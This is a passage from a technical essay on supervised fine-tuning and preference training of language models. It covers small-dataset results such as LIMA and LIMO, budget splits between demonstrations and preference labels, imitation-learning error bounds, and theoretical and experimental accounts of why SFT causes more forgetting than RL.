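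The fall from 0.41 to 0.20 is too large to be noise, since it is an average over two training runs with thousands of test prompts. Its cause is less certain, because the win rates come from models trained with both SFT and DPO, and either stage could be responsible. The researchers also used the same learning rate at every budget, and a lower one might have prevented the drop. Summaries are also hard to judge. When two of the researchers compared 50 pairs, they agreed on only 60 per cent of them.

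### The claim that a few examples are enough

The harm from a few hundred examples seems at odds with the popular claim that a model needs only a thousand good ones. That claim goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, using 1,000 demonstrations. On 300 prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and usually preferred them to answers from a model of the same size trained on 52,000 synthetic examples.

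Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and more examples of the same kind should add little. In a test with a smaller model, using sixteen times as many examples did not improve the results, but using more varied prompts and better answers did.

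A thousand examples can still contain a lot of text. Going by the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues report, their dataset has about 685,000 tokens of answers, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations. Over half of those tokens come from 200 wikiHow articles. The researchers took 750 of their examples from websites and wrote 200 answers themselves, which they found laborious and hard to scale.

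Their model was also about nine times larger than the one used by Banerjee and colleagues, and it saw each example five to ten times rather than twice. These differences may explain why 1,000 examples had a large effect in one case and 769 had little effect in the other.

Whether a small number of examples is enough also depends on how one measures success. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7 per cent of the problems on a test of school mathematics, and the second solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's in 84.4 per cent of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24 per cent. A model judge can evidently rate a fluent wrong answer above a terse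 correct one, which is a reason to be cautious about any win rate, including those in the dollar comparison.

The same researchers found that about 100 examples were enough to fix the format of the answers, while reasoning errors kept declining as they added thousands more. Accuracy P rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b differs between tasks and models. Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor but requires twice as many new examples as the last. More data keeps improving the score, at least until it nears its maximum.

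### From a thousand answers to 817 solutions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a stronger version of the claim for competition mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, on 817 problems with long worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. Training the same model instead on 100,000 examples from the NuminaMath collection lowered its score to 6.5 per cent.

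That contrast exaggerates the benefit of a small dataset. Training on a third dataset, of 114,000 examples with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, brought the score to 50.2 per cent. The two large datasets are about the same size, so the kind of solution must account for most of the gap between 6.5 and 57.1. Careful selection may have contributed the last seven points.

Finding the 817 examples took considerable work. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, ran models on them to discard the easy ones, and collected solutions from human experts and several strong models. For a later version with 800 examples, three reasoning models wrote the candidate solutions, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

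Results also depend heavily on what the model has already learned. The same 817 examples brought an older Qwen model of equal size to only 10.0 per cent on AIME. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this dependence by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. The program includes any training data it uses. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. However, models that had only been pretrained typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude.

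By this measure, both sides are partly right, because the ability is present after pretraining but drawing it out can take a lot of data. LIMO's small dataset worked on a model whose developers had already done much to draw out that ability. The measure also counts only the finished program and not the effort of finding it, just as LIMO's figure of 817 examples leaves out the millions of rejected problems.

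Researchers have since tried smaller datasets. In *LIMI* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 78 examples of agents at work scored 73.5 per cent on a benchmark, against 47.8 per cent for one fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from another dataset, though the two datasets differ in much more than size. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough for reasoning and that adding more sometimes hurts.

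Other results are less favourable. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) reports that the LIMO model solved problems reasonably well alone but was the worst of the models tested at recovering from reasoning that had gone wrong. Models trained on small datasets were not always bad at this, but their ability varied greatly from one saved version to the next. A developer who buys few examples may therefore have to spend more on testing. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the advantage of LIMO's data over lower-quality data shrinks as the models become more capable.

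### Small datasets and the alignment tax

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still weaken a model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the 817 LIMO examples and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Scores fell in nearly every subject. Engineering scores fell most, by 12.0 per cent for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 9.8 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 9.3 for Gemma2-9B-Instruct. (The researchers don't say whether these are percentage points.) Llama's average drop over the 14 subjects was 2.7.

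The training achieved its purpose, at least for Qwen, whose accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7 to 81.3 per cent. But Qwen's score on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 points.

Ye and colleagues saw the opposite in their larger model, whose score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48.0 to 66.7 per cent. The two studies used different benchmarks, training settings and model sizes, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Some of the loss in the smaller models may also come from long solutions that ran out of space or ended without a clear choice of answer, which would not necessarily mean the models had lost knowledge.

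Still, a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small alignment tax. Zhang and colleagues went through the data ten times in batches of 256, which makes between 30 and 40 updates. The effect on the model's other abilities depends on how far those updates move the weights, and a developer can move them a long way with very few examples.

### Dividing the money between answers and preferences

A developer can also spend part of the budget on preference labels, which only require someone to pick the better of two answers. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did over 1,000 training runs to find the best split. They used models that had only been pretrained, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and budgets of up to 20,000 examples, covering summaries, helpful replies, following precise instructions and school mathematics. As in the dollar comparison, a later study by two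 of the same researchers, SFT came before DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, it was better to shift towards preference labels, often to three for every demonstration. The split between the two could matter more than the total number of examples. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

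Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often answered a problem with a bare word or phrase, even when asked for step-by-step working. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, so it struggled to bring out a style the model hardly ever used. Spending less than 10 per cent of the budget on SFT first solved the problem and raised scores on analytical tests by 15 to 20 per cent. The demonstrations were worth buying here because they differed from the model's own text and supplied a format it would seldom have found by itself.

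These budgets count examples, which treats a demonstration and a label as equally expensive. For their mathematics data, which GPT-4o produced, the researchers paid 0.23 cents per demonstration and 0.11 cents per label. They also recalculated some results with demonstrations priced at between one-fifth and ten times the price of a label. At most of these prices, it was still best to buy some demonstrations and then mostly labels.

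For expert work, the ratio could be even higher, because writing a long solution takes hours. But comparing two long solutions also takes an expert's time, and the resulting label is not very useful if both are wrong.

### Work that no model can yet generate

All these comparisons involve tasks that a model can already do passably, which is why synthetic examples cost only a cent or two each. The prices for human examples are what crowdworkers charge. Banerjee and colleagues checked that their conclusions held for any price between $1.00 and $1.60, but at the $255 per expert answer in the earlier hypothetical budget, $13,000 would buy only about 51 answers. Whether those are worth more than a million synthetic answers presumably depends on the quality of the synthetic ones.

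Suppose a model answers an expert-level question correctly with probability p, and each attempt costs c to generate and v to check. A correct answer then costs (c + v)/p on average, and if p is zero, no budget is large enough to get one. If a computer can do the checking, correct answers may be cheap even when the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. If each check takes an hour of an expert's time at $85, and one attempt in ten is correct, each correct answer costs $850, over three times as much as having an expert write it. The two costs are equal when the model is right about a third of the time.

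The dollar comparison and the study of splits also tested models only on the tasks they were trained for, so neither measures any damage to other abilities. Both used small models. A stronger generator might raise the best performance achievable with synthetic data, and a larger fine-tuned model might need fewer human examples, as LIMA's results suggest.

Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could cheaply raise the performance ceiling of synthetic data. The human examples in their mixtures were general, not answers to questions the generator got wrong.

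## Mathematical analyses of learning from another author's outputs

The budget experiments show which datasets gave better models, but not why learning from another author would cause problems. Theorists have looked for explanations in mathematical models simple enough to solve on paper. One line of work, older than today's language models, studies how a learner's small departures from an expert build up over a long sequence. A newer line studies how copying an expert's correct answers could damage a model's existing knowledge.

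### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell proved the classic bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). A learner trains to imitate an expert in the situations the expert encounters, then acts alone for T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most εT².

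One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can leave the expert's path. The other comes from exposure bias, because once the learner has left that path, it may go wrong at every remaining step.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 wrong steps, which is every step, so it rules nothing out. The actual number depends on whether the learner can recover. If one wrong step ruins all the later ones, much like a sign error in the third line of a proof, the probability of still being on the path after t steps is 0.99 to the power t, and the expected number of wrong steps is about 37. If the learner always recovers at once, much like a friendly reply that continues normally after an odd word, the expected number is 1.

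Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a fix called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner trains on ordinary demonstrations and then acts by itself. For each situation the learner reaches, the expert gives the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the earlier data plus these answers, and the cycle repeats. The training data then includes recoveries from the learner's own mistakes.

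The extra loss is then roughly uεT, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own path and u is the most loss that one wrong step can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always limit that loss to 5, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 5. If even the expert can't recover from some mistakes, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100.

DAgger takes a lot of work when the expert is a person. A chemist would have to read the model's half-finished solutions, many of them wrong, supply the next step for each, and repeat this after every round of training. A teacher model can provide feedback with little compute by calculating its own probabilities for the tokens the learner wrote, as in on-policy distillation.

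### When the extra factor disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound often overstates how badly plain imitation performs. They analysed behavior cloning, the robotics term for supervised learning from demonstrations, with the log loss, which SFT also uses.

The log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole sequence. Training therefore limits the probability δ that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. If the total reward for a sequence lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected reward is at most about Rδ below the expert's. With δ = 0.01 and R = 100, the difference is at most about 1.

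This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, because a δ of 0.01 is a much stronger condition than an ε of 0.01. An error rate of 0.01 at each of 100 steps gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one departure. A learner that uses the same parameters at every step gets nT training examples from n demonstrations of T steps each, so its error per step can fall to around 1/(nT), multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the model. The chance of any departure over T steps is then around 1/n, multiplied by the same factor, so longer tasks need not require more demonstrations.

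If every step earns a reward, R and the loss both grow with T, but only linearly. For a mathematics problem with one mark for the final answer, R is 1 and the loss does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the learner, methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in the worst case.

The result requires a learner that can represent the expert exactly. The fast rate of 1/n also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert varies, the error generally falls only as 1/√n. A transformer uses the same parameters at every token, but a small model can't exactly represent how a chemist writes, and a chemist's wording varies even when answering the same question.

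*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert. It compares a trained language model's error with that of the best model of its kind, and proves that for next-token prediction the ratio of the two errors grows with the length of the text. A more robust version of the objective limits the growth to roughly linear, which is the best any next-token objective can do. With unlimited computation, another method could keep the ratio constant.

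Together, these results imply that compounding errors are a serious concern mainly when a weak model imitates a much stronger author over long outputs. They address only performance on the demonstrated task, not whether the model keeps its other abilities.

### The nearest correct solution

A prompt often has several correct answers, and the expert's may not be the one the base model prefers. Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and that A and B are both correct. Training should get rid of C, and it can do so in many ways:

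| Trained model | A | B | C | KL(trained‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answers in their old proportions | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Always gives A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Copies an expert who always writes B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The last column is in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and it puts the trained model first. For any model q that is always correct, this divergence splits into two parts:

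KL(q‖base) = −log P(correct) + KL(q‖base restricted to correct answers)

The first part is −log 0.7, or 0.36, and is the same for every fully correct model. The second part is zero only for a model that keeps the old proportions of A and B. For the model that copies the expert, it is log 7, or 1.95. That extra movement comes entirely from the expert's preference for B, since A was just as correct.

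Shenfeld and colleagues use this identity to explain why RL stays close to its starting point. Sampling answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones gives exactly the first row of the table. They show that, when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a step of RL moves the model towards this filtered version of itself. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this step with samples from the updated model converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL(trained‖base). SFT has no such tendency, because it moves the model towards the demonstrator's distribution, however far that is from the base model.

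The argument supports a distribution of answers, and RL is only one way to reach it. In the example, SFT on a dataset with six As for every B would produce the same distribution.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. It requires the possible models to form an exponential family, a set of distributions whose log-probabilities depend linearly on the parameters, apart from a normalising term. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy this, so real training may not reach the nearest solution. They also assume that the models give every answer some probability and that one of them is perfectly correct. Taken literally, these assumptions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit that training approaches.

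A third condition, which matters even in the simplest case, is that each round must fit the filtered distribution exactly, or with errors that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Ordinary RL takes small steps instead. When the parameters are the three answers' scores, an exact RL step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times (its reward minus the average reward). The average is 0.7, so the changes are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for B and 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21 for C. With a learning rate of 1, A's probability rises from 0.600 to 0.675, while B's falls from 0.100 to 0.097 even though B is correct.

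If this continues, A crowds out B. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, note that without a KL penalty the model collapses onto whichever valid options were most likely at the start. In the example, the model ends in the second row of the table, at 0.51 nats, and needs a tiny penalty to reach the first row. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit penalty in their experiments with language models. RL without a penalty therefore does not strictly find the nearest solution even in this example, though the practical difference may be small, since 0.51 is still far below 2.30.

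Their theorem uses KL(trained‖base), but KL(base‖trained) best predicted forgetting in their experiments. In the example, KL(base‖trained) is infinite for all three trained models, because the base model sometimes gives C and they never do. If each model leaves a probability of 0.001 on any answer it has otherwise dropped, the three values are 1.46, 1.87 and 5.32. These rank the models in the same order as KL(trained‖base), so the mismatch doesn't matter here, though the two directions can disagree in other cases.

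A larger gap is that the theorem covers only one task. It describes how far the model moves on the new prompts but does not connect that distance to performance on other tasks, such as translation or arithmetic. The evidence for that connection is experimental, and Shenfeld and colleagues concede that they have no mechanistic account of it.

### Two modes and a choice of target

Chen and colleagues analyze forgetting in terms of the shape of the model's distribution. In their experiments with language models, SFT caused more forgetting than RL. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the two methods' divergences, since SFT's, KL(target‖model), is mode-covering and RL's, KL(model‖target), is mode-seeking.

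They explored this in a simulation where each answer is a point on a line. The target distribution has two humps, an old one at −3 with three-quarters of the probability and a new one at 3.5 with the rest. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap between the model and the old hump, and stopped when the model had gained 90% of the possible overlap with the new one.

When the model had only one hump, the results matched the usual expectation. The SFT version lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old hump and the RL version lost 0.70, because a single hump has to stretch or move under either method.

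The result changed when the model started with two humps, at −3.5 and 0.5. The RL version moved the hump at 0.5 to 3.5 and left the other almost unchanged, because the model's samples near −3 already matched the target there. The SFT version learned only from samples of the new hump, and training can make those samples likelier by taking probability away from the old hump. It lost 0.12 of the old overlap. At a learning rate 15 times lower, it kept the old hump but failed to learn the new one.

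Chen and colleagues consider the two-hump case closer to a real language model, which can already do many things. However, it is a simulation with chosen numbers, and they say a theoretical proof is still missing. In further runs, the RL version also began to forget as they moved the new hump further from the spare one.

The comparison depends on the old hump being part of the RL target. If the target contained only the new hump, minimising KL(model‖target) would very heavily penalise any probability left at −3. The SFT version is trained on no samples from the old hump. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that, for mixtures with any finite number of humps, minimising KL(data‖model) on data from only some of the humps drives the weight on all the others to exactly zero at the optimum.

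When the humps barely overlap, a model with a quarter of its weight on the new hump has a loss of −log 0.25, or 1.39, from poor weighting. This loss falls to zero only when all the weight is on the new hump. If the SFT data also included old examples, with three old for every new one, the best weights would be three-quarters on the old hump and a quarter on the new, so the old hump would survive. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point that this kind of comparison changes the target as well as the direction of the divergence.

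It is also unclear what produces the old hump in the target of real RL. Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.05 in their main language-model experiments, so a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight in the target by e²⁰, or about 485 million. An unrewarded answer to the same prompt would practically vanish, so the old hump has to represent either other correct answers or answers to other prompts.

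If it represents other prompts, the picture leaves out something essential, because points on a line have no prompts. A language model reads the prompt before it answers, so it can in principle put all its probability on the new behaviour for chemistry questions and none on it for translations. Whether it does depends on how its parameters link one prompt to another.

In the results so far, Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(base‖trained) the "forward" divergence, while Chen and colleagues use that name for KL(target‖model).

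| Result | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Nearest-solution theorem (Shenfeld and colleagues) | KL(trained‖base) |
| Predictor of forgetting (Shenfeld and colleagues) | KL(base‖trained) |
| SFT with two humps (Chen and colleagues) | KL(target‖model) |
| RL with two humps (Chen and colleagues) | KL(model‖target) |
| Loss of unseen humps (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan) | KL(data‖model) |

### How a teacher's style can cause errors

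In an October 2026 paper, Liang and colleagues added prompts back into the analysis and asked how training a model on correct answers could make it give wrong answers on a task it had already mastered.

In their model, a prompt is a list of numbers and an answer is a single token. The tokens fall into two classes, each with M wordings of the same answer, just as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. The same direction in the space of prompts determines which class is correct for every task. Tasks differ in their typical prompt and in the wordings preferred by their teachers, who always answer correctly.

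To score a token, the model multiplies each of the token's weights by the corresponding number representing the prompt, then adds the results. Liang and colleagues split these weights into the average for the token's class, which represents meaning, and the token's deviation from that average, which represents style.

They first prove that SFT and RL change the meaning part in the same direction and differ only in speed. If the model gives the correct class a total probability of P, the RL change is P times the SFT change. The two are therefore nearly equal at P = 0.9, but RL learns a hundred times more slowly at P = 0.01.

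They differ in kind on style. If the model starts with no preference between wordings, RL treats all the wordings in a class identically, because they have the same probability and earn the same reward, so no preference ever develops. SFT raises the wording that the teacher chose. Averaged over the new task's prompts, the part of this change unrelated to the correct answer is

½ × learning rate × (teacher's probability for the wording − 1/M) × average prompt

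The last factor causes the problem because the model associates the teacher's usual wording with whatever features the new task's prompts share, and old prompts may have those features too.

Liang and colleagues simulated an example in which each prompt has two numbers. The sign of the first determines the correct class, and the second reflects only the task, averaging 2 on the old task and 3 on the new one. Each class has two wordings. The new teacher uses both wordings of the negative class equally often, but uses one wording of the positive class 99 per cent of the time.

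One averaged SFT update with a learning rate of 0.1 can make the model answer an old prompt incorrectly, even when every demonstration is correct. For the old prompt (−0.1, 2), the negative class is correct, and the meaning part favours it by 0.10. But style adds about 0.1 × 0.49 × 1.5 × 2, or 0.15, to the score of the favoured positive wording, which is enough to give it the highest score of the four tokens.

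The error in this example depends on the model answering with its single most likely token. The correct class still holds just over 52 per cent of the total probability, almost exactly as before the update, but that probability is split between correct tokens, so an incorrect token is the most likely. The update would hardly have changed a model that sampled its answers at random.

The main theorem of Liang and colleagues generalises the example. It assumes that both methods start from a model that is perfect on the old task and has no style preference, that the new task's average prompt is not zero, and that the teacher's preference is stronger in one class than in the other. For a limited stretch of training, SFT then makes errors on both tasks, with a probability that the theorem bounds from below, while RL makes none. Unlike the earlier results, the theorem tracks the model's weights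 rather than its KL divergence from the base model, although minimising the SFT loss still minimises KL(teacher‖model).

### How far the assumptions carry

Liang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the error on the old task eventually falls to zero, because the meaning part keeps growing until it outweighs the style preference, which remains. In the two-number simulation, the error rose to 13.4 per cent and then fell to 1.25 per cent after a million small steps. Errors are guaranteed only for the first three steps of that run, but they continued long afterwards.

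Performance fell more on the new task than on the old one, with errors peaking at 19.4 per cent. The starting model could already do the new task perfectly, so it could learn only style from the teacher. The theorem isolates one cause of damage, but it doesn't cover the usual reason for fine-tuning, which is to teach a model something it can't do.

These proofs use population updates, which average over every possible prompt. With 25 prompts for each of eight tasks, chance variation made RL err as well, though SFT still forgot more at every learning rate Liang and colleagues tried. They also prove a lower upper bound for RL than for SFT on how far the weights can stray from the direction that determines the correct answer. In the simulations, SFT strayed between ten and a hundred times more than RL by their squared measure, though the bounds alone don't prove that RL strays less.

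The proof also assumes that RL computes its update exactly, by summing over all possible answers, whereas in practice RL samples only a few. When a sampled wording earns a reward, its score rises relative to the other wordings in its class, which creates an accidental preference for it. These preferences average out to zero at first, and sampling more answers makes them smaller. In simulations, forgetting approached that of exact RL as the number of samples increased.

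Liang and colleagues reversed up to 20 per cent of rewards at random, and RL with averaged updates still caused little forgetting. Systematic errors are a harder case. The argument that RL is insensitive to style assumes that different wordings of the same answer receive equal rewards, and a reward model that consistently scores long or confident answers higher would violate that assumption.

The assumption that the model starts with no style preference is also unrealistic, since every language model has habits. RL would tend to strengthen an existing habit, just as it favoured A over B in the earlier example, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

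The model is linear, with a fixed representation of each prompt. This is close to training only the last layer of a network, whereas SFT usually changes earlier layers too. In the model, a single set of weights can also solve every task, so learning a new task never requires giving up anything the old one needs. If two tasks did conflict, RL might cause forgetting too, for reasons unrelated to an author's style.

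Two control experiments support the proposed mechanism. The gap between SFT and RL with averaged updates disappeared when the teachers had no preference between wordings, and also when the average prompt was zero. In this model, another author's text therefore does harm only when it has a lopsided style, prompts on different tasks share features, and training stops before the meaning part has caught up. The last condition depends partly on tuning, so the theorem gives some support to both sides of the dispute over what causes forgetting.

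### Strategies that the training prompts support

A habit of reasoning can have larger effects than a choice of wording. Cheng and colleagues analyse a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training the language model on some prompts changes which strategy it picks for others, to the extent that the prompts' representations overlap.

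A strategy's total for an old prompt is the sum of that prompt's overlaps with every training prompt on which the strategy works. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL, with a KL(trained‖base) penalty that shrinks towards zero, ends up using only the strategies with the highest total, in the same proportions as the base model. For SFT, the total includes only the training prompts on which the expert demonstrated the strategy, and every strategy below the highest total ends with a probability of zero.

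Suppose A, B and C are now strategies, which the base model uses on an old prompt with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only B works on that prompt. Two training prompts overlap equally with the old one. A and B both work on each, but the expert uses A both times. Under RL, A and B tie for the highest total, so the model keeps both and drops C, and the probability of B rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Under SFT, only A has the highest total, so B disappears and the model can no longer solve the old prompt.

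RL can also cause forgetting if the example changes slightly. Suppose A and C are the strategies that work on the second training prompt. A then works on two prompts and B on only one, so RL also eliminates B. RL preserves the base model's preferences among the surviving strategies, but this doesn't help if an old task needs a strategy that was eliminated. The theorem therefore implies that forgetting is more likely with SFT, but not that RL is safe. It also suggests that an SFT dataset with several strategies for similar problems should cause less forgetting than one written by an expert who favours a single method.

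The all-or-nothing outcomes occur only in the limit of very long training. At any earlier point, the weaker strategies still have some probability, though less than they started with. The proof also assumes that the training prompts have unrelated representations and that the model is flexible enough to fit them all perfectly.

The fixed list of strategies is harder to check. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 more from the same model after RL on mathematics, then had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the theory. Yet 12.7 per cent of the solutions after RL used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16 for that question. Some of these strategies may be new, but others may just have been rare in the base model, since a strategy with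 a probability of 2 per cent has a 72 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

The theory also implies that the match between author and learner matters. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same 40,000 mathematics demonstrations, all written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen3-14B-Base, from the same family as the author, improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and got worse on many others. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to compatibility with the author, but the two learners also differ in their pretraining, and Gemma had already been instruction-tuned. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same learner on demonstrations from different authors.

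## Experiments that change who wrote the demonstrations

Many researchers have kept the learner and the questions the same and changed only the answers. But two authors rarely differ in just one respect. A chemist and a language model answering the same question will choose different words, but they may also draw on different facts, use different methods and write at different lengths, and one of them may be wrong. The conclusions an experiment can support depend on how many of these differences the researchers controlled.

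### The same questions with human and model answers

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, on answers written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The questions covered school mathematics, algebra, common sense and programming, with at most 1,000 from each dataset. They measured how well an answer fitted the learner by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the learner gave the answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. Human answers had much higher perplexity than answers from language models.

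Mistral's scores, in per cent, were:

| Training questions | Author of the answers | School mathematics | Algebra | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 |
| School mathematics | People | 43.4 | 16.2 | 59.4 |
| School mathematics | GPT-4 | 59.7 | 24.6 | 59.7 |
| Algebra | People | 26.4 | 20.6 | 55.4 |
| Algebra | GPT-4 | 55.3 | 30.2 | 60.8 |
| Common sense | People | 25.8 | 13.4 | 68.0 |
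| Common sense | GPT-4 | 46.2 | 22.3 | 72.2 |

The researchers gave GPT-4 the correct choices for the commonsense questions, so the human and GPT-4 demonstrations had the same answers and differed only in their explanations. Training on the human explanations cut Mistral's score on school mathematics from 41.3 to 25.8 per cent, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 46.2. Llama's score fell from 35.0 to 13.2 per cent with human explanations and rose to 37.9 with GPT-4's. Some of the drop may have occurred because a model trained on brief explanations can skip the working that a mathematics problem needs. In programming, the choice of author made less difference and the results were less consistent.

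Language models tend to write more detailed answers than people do, which could explain their advantage. Ren, Wu and Liu tested this by having GPT-4 expand the human algebra solutions into detailed steps. The expanded solutions averaged 484 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-4's own. Mistral still scored only 22.3 per cent after training on them, so more detail evidently does not explain the advantage by itself.

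They also tried to vary only the wording. GPT-4 or Claude answered each question and then paraphrased its answer, and the researchers sorted the versions into a low-perplexity set, with more familiar wording, and a high-perplexity set. The low-perplexity set gave better results in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. Trained on GPT-4's algebra solutions, for example, Mistral scored 30.3 per cent with the low-perplexity set and 23.1 per cent with the high-perplexity set.

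This is good evidence that wording matters, but it may overstate how much. With Claude as the author, the low-perplexity set has the same scores as Claude's original answers, so the other set probably consists of the paraphrases. A model that rewords a good solution may also make it clumsier or introduce mistakes.

### Rewriting answers in the learner's own words

If familiar wording helps, the model being trained could rewrite the demonstrations itself. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-chat each question with its reference answer and asked it to rewrite the answer in its own words. For mathematics, they kept the rewritten answer only if it ended in the right number, and otherwise used the original. They then compared training on the original dataset with training on the rewritten one, using nearly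 identical settings. Most of their runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

Training on the original answers in a dataset of software function calls raised the score on that task from 19.6 to 34.8 per cent, but lowered the score on school mathematics from 29.4 to 21.5 and on a programming test from 13.4 to 9.8. Training on rewritten answers instead gave scores of 36.6, 29.1 and 15.2. The programming test has only 164 problems, so the gap between 9.8 and 15.2 is nine problems, but rewriting also reduced forgetting in most of the other comparisons.

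The largest effects were on general helpfulness. A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's replies to those of an older OpenAI model in 66.0 per cent of cases before training. After training on school mathematics, this fell to 23.4 per cent with the original solutions but was almost unchanged, at 66.7 per cent, with the rewritten ones. The original solutions are terse, and the model presumably became terse in conversation too. A judge would mark that down even if the model had lost no ability.

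Rewriting preserved less of the model's safety. The share of safe replies to harmful requests with an adversarial suffix fell from 88.9 to 54.8 per cent after training on the original mathematics solutions, and to 65.6 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting also did little to protect function calling when the model trained on programming. The score fell from 19.6 to 3.6 per cent with the original demonstrations and to 8.0 per cent with the rewritten ones.

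When Yang and colleagues raised the share of rewritten answers in the training data, both forgetting and the distance the weights moved declined steadily. The new wording may have protected the old abilities directly, or only by producing smaller updates. If smaller updates were the reason, a lower learning rate on the original answers might have reduced forgetting about as much. An experiment that holds the learning rate fixed can't separate the two explanations.

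Ren, Wu and Liu had the model being trained answer first, then had GPT-4 correct its mistakes with as few changes as possible. After training on its own corrected answers, Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on school mathematics and 31.4 on algebra, close to the 59.7 and 30.2 it reached with answers GPT-4 wrote from scratch. Corrected answers from Llama worked nearly as well for Mistral, at 54.7 and 29.7. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on text that reads like a language model's, whichever model wrote it.

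### Selecting answers that fit

A developer who already has several answers to each prompt can choose which one to train on. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes GRAPE, which collects good answers from existing datasets and various models, then trains the base model on the answer to each prompt that is closest to what it would have written. GRAPE does not rely solely on the base model's own answers, because that could reinforce the model's biases and stop it from learning anything new.

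The best selection of demonstrations depends on the learner. *Overcoming Prior Barriers* (2026) reports a method that picks 5,000 demonstrations from a common pool, using estimates that depend partly on the model being trained. It chose a different mixture of sources for Mistral-7B than for Qwen2.5-7B. For both models, it picked fewer examples from WizardLM, a collection of model-written answers, than random selection would have, and more from Dolly and OASST1, which people wrote. Model-written demonstrations are therefore not necessarily the ones that best fit the learner.

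### Facts the model did not know

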